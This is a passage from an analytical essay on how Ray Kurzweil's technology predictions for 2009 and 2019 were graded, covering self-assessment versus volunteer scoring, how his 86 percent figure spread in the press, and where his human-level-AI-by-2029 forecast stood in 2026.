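### Words, dates and facts

Much of the remaining gap comes from the meaning of ordinary words. One reader of the 2013 results would call something "common" if it was not surprising to see it, and "typical" if it was surprising not to. This reader thought Kurzweil used "typical" for things it was not surprising to see, and "common" for anything on sale. The 2010 report lends this some support. In it, Kurzweil wrote that having a dozen computers on and around the body was arguably "typical" already and would become "very common" within a couple of years.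 Most people would probably use the two words in the opposite order.

Nouns cause similar trouble. Kurzweil marked as correct his forecast that at least half of all transactions would be conducted online, citing mainly the trillions of dollars that banks and traders exchanged every day in currency markets. A grader who took "transactions" to mean shopping would probably have marked it false. Kurzweil also marked as correct his forecast that most users would have servers in their homes and offices, counting digital video recorders and a person's main computer as servers.

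In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future* listed forecasts from the 1999 book. One commenter scored the list twice and found nine of 31 correct on a generous reading but only two on a strict one. The difference shows how much such choices affect the score, but both scores came a year before the deadline, so they are not a final measure of how well the forecasts did.

Lateness does not explain the gap. The volunteers allowed two extra years for forecasts to come true and still gave them a score of only 42 percent, while Kurzweil gave himself 78 percent even without his late forecasts.

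It is harder to tell whether Kurzweil or the volunteers knew the facts better. Kurzweil had complained that critics were ignorant of current technology, which he noted could change quickly. In November 2009, he wrote, some observers thought good speech recognition on a cell phone was still far off, and a month later a dictation app was the most popular free app for the iPhone. The volunteers had the advantage of grading about three years later, when such products were familiar, but they may have missed some specialized uses of technology, such as medical or military ones.

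Assessors' mistakes may also lower the score on average. One commenter pointed out that most randomly generated predictions would be false, so readers who misunderstand a forecast at random are more likely to turn a success into a failure than the reverse. The same commenter suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's evidence and measuring how many grades they changed. This would have been a good test because it would have separated disagreements about facts from disagreements about wording.

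### Objections to the outside scores

Kurzweil does not appear to have answered Armstrong's assessments. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) carries his earlier reply to Knapp, in which he called Knapp's headline "blatantly inaccurate" and referred readers to his own detailed 2010 report. He could reasonably make the same reply to Armstrong, because the report, whatever its faults, gives a reason for each grade. Outsiders can see the volunteers' grades but usually not the facts behind them. Only about a quarter of the volunteers' assessments came with any comment, and Armstrong did not publish the comments because some were very informal and the volunteers had not written them for publication.

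The volunteers were also a small, self-selected group, and most people who follow Less Wrong or a futurology forum know more about technology than the general public. It is unclear how this would affect the score, since such people might be sympathetic to Kurzweil or might hold him to a higher standard. One commenter argued that the volunteers would lean toward "false" because pessimism protects people from disappointment and from looking foolish. Knapp, who reviewed the forecasts separately for *Forbes*, also found most of them wrong, and The New Atlantis welcomed that review as a substitute for one its own bloggers had planned.

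All the volunteers knew whose forecasts they were grading. After the 2012 test, one reader had proposed hiring students or online workers and not telling them whose forecasts they were. The reader also suggested giving some graders reversed statements, such as "Technology X will not be ubiquitous" instead of "Technology X will be ubiquitous." If graders were consistent, the shares agreeing with the two versions would add up to about 100 percent or less. If 50 percent agreed with one version and 65 percent with the other, the 15 points above 100 would show that people tend to accept whatever statement they see.

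The reader expected a total above 100 percent, because studies of horoscopes and psychic readings have found this kind of bias. If that guess was right, the volunteers' scores were too high. Armstrong liked the idea but did not use reversed statements in 2013.

### The missing baseline

Armstrong concluded from the 2013 results that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment." He argued that even 30 percent was much better than chance, because most of the forecasts were not simple yes-or-no questions and could have failed in many ways. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, the answer was that it was a subjective impression. Another reader objected that chance was the wrong comparison, since anyone with basic knowledge of the world would do better than random guessing. It is more useful to compare Kurzweil's record with how well an informed person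 would have done in 1999.

That depends on how many of the forecasts were easy. Aaron Saenz, a writer for the technology website Singularity Hub, argued in 2011 that many of them were obvious. If so, Kurzweil could get a high score mostly from safe predictions, such as the one about local roads, even if most of his surprising ones were wrong. The volunteers could not allow for this, because Armstrong had told them not to penalize triviality.

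It is hard, however, to judge afterward whether a prediction was obvious, because no one can go back and ask what informed people expected at the time. Readers disagreed, for example, about the 1999 book's prediction that China would emerge as a powerful economic player. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that this "was not so clear" when he made the prediction. One reader thought it was easy, since China was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and was growing faster than the six above it. Another answered that fast-growing economies often stall, as Japan's had, and that people who call China's rise obvious should be willing to bet on its next decade.

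The forecasts are also correlated. Someone who expects chips to keep improving can make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, and most of these will succeed or fail together. The 172 statements therefore provide much less evidence about a forecaster's skill than 172 unrelated predictions would.

Readers proposed several ways to build a baseline. One was to ask non-experts which of a new set of forecasts they believed, then wait ten years and compare. Another reader had already done something similar by accident, having read the 1999 book in high school when it came out and marked in the margins whether each forecast seemed right. Even a complete set of such notes would be an imperfect comparison, because agreeing with a good forecast is easier than thinking of it. In the 2008 discussion, a commenter had asked for a probability for each forecast and a rival forecast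 of the same events, neither of which Kurzweil's book provides.

The strangest proposal was to use a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. It forecast that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory. Ordinary new computers that year had a gigabyte or more, so following the exponential trend would have produced a much better forecast. But this is only one forecast, and it tests the trend in hardware rather than Kurzweil's descriptions of daily life.

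The records of other well-known futurists give a rough comparison. Holden Karnofsky reported on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022 that Isaac Asimov got about half of his forecasts right, Arthur C. Clarke had a similar rate, and Robert Heinlein was closer to 35 percent. Kurzweil's 42 percent falls within this range, but the other three forecast 30 years or more ahead, which is much harder than forecasting ten years ahead. Karnofsky also wrote that there was no clear numerical standard for a good score.

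Armstrong's criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment compares two sets of grades for the same chapter, so it does not need a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues inferred from the gap between the grades that Kurzweil does not make good use of feedback. They advised readers to trust his model of exponential growth in computing more than his personal judgment, but they called his broader law, which covers biological evolution and all of technology, "almost certainly in error."

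They also credited Kurzweil with an impressive ability to foresee how computing trends would affect the world. The 2008 discussion contains some evidence against this. One commenter separated the purely technical forecasts on Yudkowsky's list from those that also depended on social or economic change, and scored the first group at six of seven and the second at five of 24. This was one person's count, made before the deadline and with many half points. Sorting the 2013 grades the same way would be a better test, and the anonymized data are public.

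## How the 86 percent figure spread as later forecasts came due

Kurzweil's score soon began to circulate without any mention that he had awarded it himself. In late 2012, Big Think's *Why Ray Kurzweil’s Predictions Are Right 86% of the Time* credited him with a "stunning 86% accuracy rate." The numbers match the 2010 report, but Big Think described the 147 forecasts as the ones he had made "since the 1990's," when they all came from one chapter of one book and concerned one year. It also explained "essentially correct" as "off by a year or two," a tighter margin than Kurzweil's own. The article ended by applying the score to future forecasts, telling readers who adopted his method that they had "an 86% chance of beating the house."

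Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated Big Think's sentence about the 147 predictions almost word for word. In October 2015 KurzweilAI.net carried a summary of an article in the technology outlet Futurism that credited Kurzweil with "an astonishing 86% accuracy rate," a score he had given himself.

Kurzweil was more careful than his admirers about what the figure covered. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he said it came from a paper on 147 predictions about 2009, of which "86% were correct, 78% were exactly to the year." He did not add that he had written the paper. "Exactly to the year" is also an overstatement, because he had marked a forecast correct if it was true by the end of 2009, even if it had come true earlier. His own company's cell phone reading machine, for example, came out in 2008.

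The figure was still in use in 2026. Diamandis (2026), in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, traced it to a report that Kurzweil published in 2010. Diamandis was inviting readers to a five-hour event with Kurzweil, open to anyone who bought 100 copies of Diamandis's new book. He praised Kurzweil's timing and listed self-driving cars among the successes, but Kurzweil himself had judged that his forecast of automated highway driving was off by about ten years. AI Scroll's *Ray Kurzweil's 'The Singularity Is Near'* called the figure a "hit rate" and ranked Kurzweil far above other futurists. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* more cautiously called it a "claimed accuracy rate," but described the 147 forecasts as quantifiable, though many were not.

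Skeptical coverage could lose its point when excerpted. A website that collects press coverage has an excerpt from Aaron Saenz's Singularity Hub article, *Kurzweil defends his predictions again* (2011). The excerpt includes the joke that Kurzweil had given himself "a high B" and the remark that if you debate all 147 statements, you are probably "wasting your time," but it ends before Saenz argues that many of the forecasts were obvious. Someone who read only the excerpt could easily think Saenz was telling Kurzweil's critics to stop quibbling.

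### Luu's seven percent

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked the claim as Diamandis had repeated it. The article containing the claim cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu found a copy of the list archived around that time and graded it. He scored 59 entries and judged four of them correct, or 7 percent. When he included a few more that he thought could arguably count, the result was seven out of 62, or 11 percent.

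Luu's score and Kurzweil's mostly cover different forecasts. The Wikipedia list draws on more than one book and starts with a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985. Only 15 of its entries are for 2009, while about 40 are for 2019, which Kurzweil could not have graded in 2010. The 7 percent therefore shows that the list was poor evidence for the claim it accompanied, but not that his grades for 2009 were wrong.

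Luu also graded strictly. He took each entry as written, counted near misses as misses and required every part of a compound forecast to be true. Kurzweil had forecast that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marked this false because both had to be in wide use, although neural networks were by then and this was one of Kurzweil's better calls. He also left out one of Kurzweil's most accurate forecasts, that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second, because he considered peak speed a meaningless measure. He skipped looking up a few entries, on subjects such as nanotechnology, explaining that the score was already too low for them to matter.

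Luu's comments on the successful forecasts are more useful than the percentage. One correct forecast was that the world economy would not collapse. Another was that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be widely used, and this required only that their slow growth continue. Luu argued that calling a low score respectable for such bold forecasts, as Kurzweil's defenders sometimes do, would be fair only if some of the bold ones had come true.

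### The forecasts for 2019

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong ran a better test of the later forecasts by repeating his earlier exercise with the 1999 book's chapter on 2019. He divided the chapter into 105 statements and sent them in random order to volunteers. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. The 34 graders made 3,078 assessments, nearly six times as many as the nine volunteers had made in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

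| Grade | Forecasts for 2009 | Forecasts for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Percentages are rounded. The share of "true" grades fell by more than half, and half of all the assessments were plainly "false." After seeing the results for 2009, one reader had written down a guess of 35 to 45 percent "false," which was too optimistic.

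These are percentages of assessments, and Luu objected to reading them as percentages of forecasts. He averaged the volunteers' grades for each statement, on their scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. Only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true," so he suggested that the accuracy was closer to 3 percent than to 12. But averaging pulls grades toward the middle, which makes the forecasts look less false as well as less true. A statement that half the volunteers call true and half call false gets a 3, the same as one that nobody could decide. By the same method, only 32 statements, or 30 percent, rounded to "false," compared with the 50 percent in the table.

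Luu also argued that the pooled percentages meant little because some volunteers had skipped statements. But the 24 people who graded every statement supplied 2,520 of the assessments, or 82 percent, and Armstrong found that the percentages stayed the same to two significant figures when he left out the four volunteers who had skipped around.

The volunteers unanimously marked five statements false, and all five were about virtual reality and simulated presence:

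- Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes.
- People can be fooled about whether someone is physically present.
- An all-enveloping tactile environment is widely available and fully convincing.
- People commonly use these technologies for medical examinations and sex.
- People often prefer virtual sex even when their partner is nearby.

The last two forecasts could hardly come true without the third, so the five errors are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. Still, that mistake was about something Kurzweil had described at length and expected to change how people lived.

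The statement with the best average, 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. A forecast that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases recorded practically their every move, came next at 1.4. Armstrong thought the privacy forecast was far from trivial to make in 1999, and it holds up very well. He also defended the underclass forecast, arguing that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but it is hard to give a forecaster much credit for expecting poverty to last 20 years.

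Armstrong had asked the volunteers to judge the world of 2019 and ignore the months since, which included the start of the pandemic. One reader pointed out that two forecasts, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but became true in 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had not wanted to use it that way, and Kurzweil could not have predicted from the trend in computing prices when they would.

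Kurzweil does not appear to have published his own item-by-item grading of his forecasts for 2019. Such a grading would have been useful because it could have applied his 2010 rules to a chapter that outsiders judged much less successful. Some forecasters grade their own predictions every year. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes how the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* graded two of its ten predictions from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The report grades a compound prediction on all its conditions, not only the easiest one. Counting the partly right predictions as successes would have raised its score from 20 percent to 70 percent.

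### Right but early

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the future right and the dates wrong. Readers of the 2020 results proposed two testable versions of this claim. The first is that everything arrives ten years later than he forecast. The second is that everything takes twice as long as he forecast, so something he predicted in 1999 for 20 years ahead would take 40. The reader who compared them gave the first a 15 percent chance of being right and the second 25 percent. Armstrong expected neither to be right and thought that some forecasts would prove correct, some premature and some simply wrong.

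The second version is easier to explain than a constant ten-year delay. If computing power doubles every two years rather than every year as Kurzweil expected, everything that depends on it takes twice as long. Luu recalled that undergraduate classes around 2000 already taught that gains in chip performance would become harder to get. For a constant ten-year delay, progress would have had to stall for a decade and then resume at the speed Kurzweil predicted.

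For the 2009 forecasts the two versions cannot be told apart, since both put them in 2019. They differ for later dates.

| Forecast in the 1999 book | Kurzweil's date | If ten years early | If twice as fast | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by speaking | 2009 | 2019 | 2019 | Still false; most people type |
| People routinely use translating machines in conversation | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 | Widely available and much improved |
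| Convincing full-body virtual touch is widely available | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 | Not close |
| Carbon nanotube lattices are a prevalent form of computer circuitry | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 | False; processors still use silicon transistors |
| Computers reach human-level intelligence | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 | Arguably met already |

No single delay fits all of these forecasts. Dictation is accurate enough, and people talk to AI systems at length, but keyboards are still in use after the extra time that both versions of the defense allow. Translation has done much better. In 2022 Luu still called the results comically bad, though good enough to help a tourist get around, and a few years later ordinary phones could translate a live conversation well. Software that makes art and music, also forecast for 2019, became common only a few years late. But nanotubes and full-body touch would need a sudden change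 to arrive by 2029, and there is no sign that they are halfway through a 40-year schedule. The defense works best for forecasts about language and AI, and worst for those that require new materials or physical equipment.

A rising score would not prove the defense right either. Armstrong noted that many of the forecasts would stay true once they came true. The total should therefore rise over time for almost any forecaster who expects technology to advance.

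The date of a forecast can also move, as it did with Kurzweil's forecast about aging. In his 2001 essay for the site, he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so the average person's remaining years would stop shrinking. He put the current gain at almost half a year annually, but Luu found that it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the threshold to come by 2029. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reported him as saying that aging could stop being a one-way street within about a decade. The goal was ten years away in 2001, 13 in 2016 and about ten in 2026, although the remaining time should shrink if a forecaster is merely early.

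### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is doing much better. In 1999 he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and Diamandis recalls that even AI researchers thought this wildly optimistic. It may now prove cautious. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described ten days in November 2026 in which AI systems helped produce major results in the theory of computation and a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years. VentureBeat did not think the Singularity had arrived, because people still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies. The same month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Kurzweil expects it only in the 2030s,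 according to Penguin, which published his latest book on the Singularity.

Whether the forecast has already come true depends on what "human-level" means. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had given a definition or a test. It measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. One of these, ARC-AGI-3, requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

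Stricter definitions lead to later dates. Lee cites LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters that defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics, so 2050 may already be too late an estimate. Its definition is clear enough to grade, unlike the *State of AI Report*'s own prediction of "AGI 2027."

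The 1999 forecast falls somewhere between these. AI systems already outperform nearly everyone at many kinds of intellectual work, including some at the frontier of research, and three years remain until 2029. Kurzweil would be far wrong only if human-level AI were defined very demandingly or progress halted abruptly. He has not changed the date. In September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still expected human-level AI around 2029, and a merger with machines that could multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

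The terms of his bet with Mitch Kapor are more exact. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Three judges each hold two-hour typed interviews with a computer and with three people. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the three people. This test is much harder than the usual Turing test, and its rules leave little room for the arguments over wording that surround the 2009 forecasts.

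Computers have already passed an easier version of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes and then say which was the person. When the researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, the judges chose it 73 percent of the time. This result does not settle the bet, which gives judges two hours, 24 times as long to notice something odd. Nobody appears to have held the full contest yet. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, but their makers generally train them to be useful and to acknowledge that they are AI, so someone would probably have to prepare one specially to pass as a person for two hours, including by making human mistakes.

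A win for Kurzweil would not change his grades for 2009 and 2019, which record what had happened by those dates. It also would not support the claim that he is right but early, because the two versions of that claim imply that human-level AI would not arrive until 2039 or 2059. It would add one more correct forecast to his record, and a far more important one than his forecast that cables would disappear.

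It would also support only part of his reasoning. He was right that AI would need enormous amounts of computing, but he expected the software to come from copying the brain. The leading AI systems instead learned mostly from human-written text and from practice on tasks, using networks that only loosely resemble the brain.
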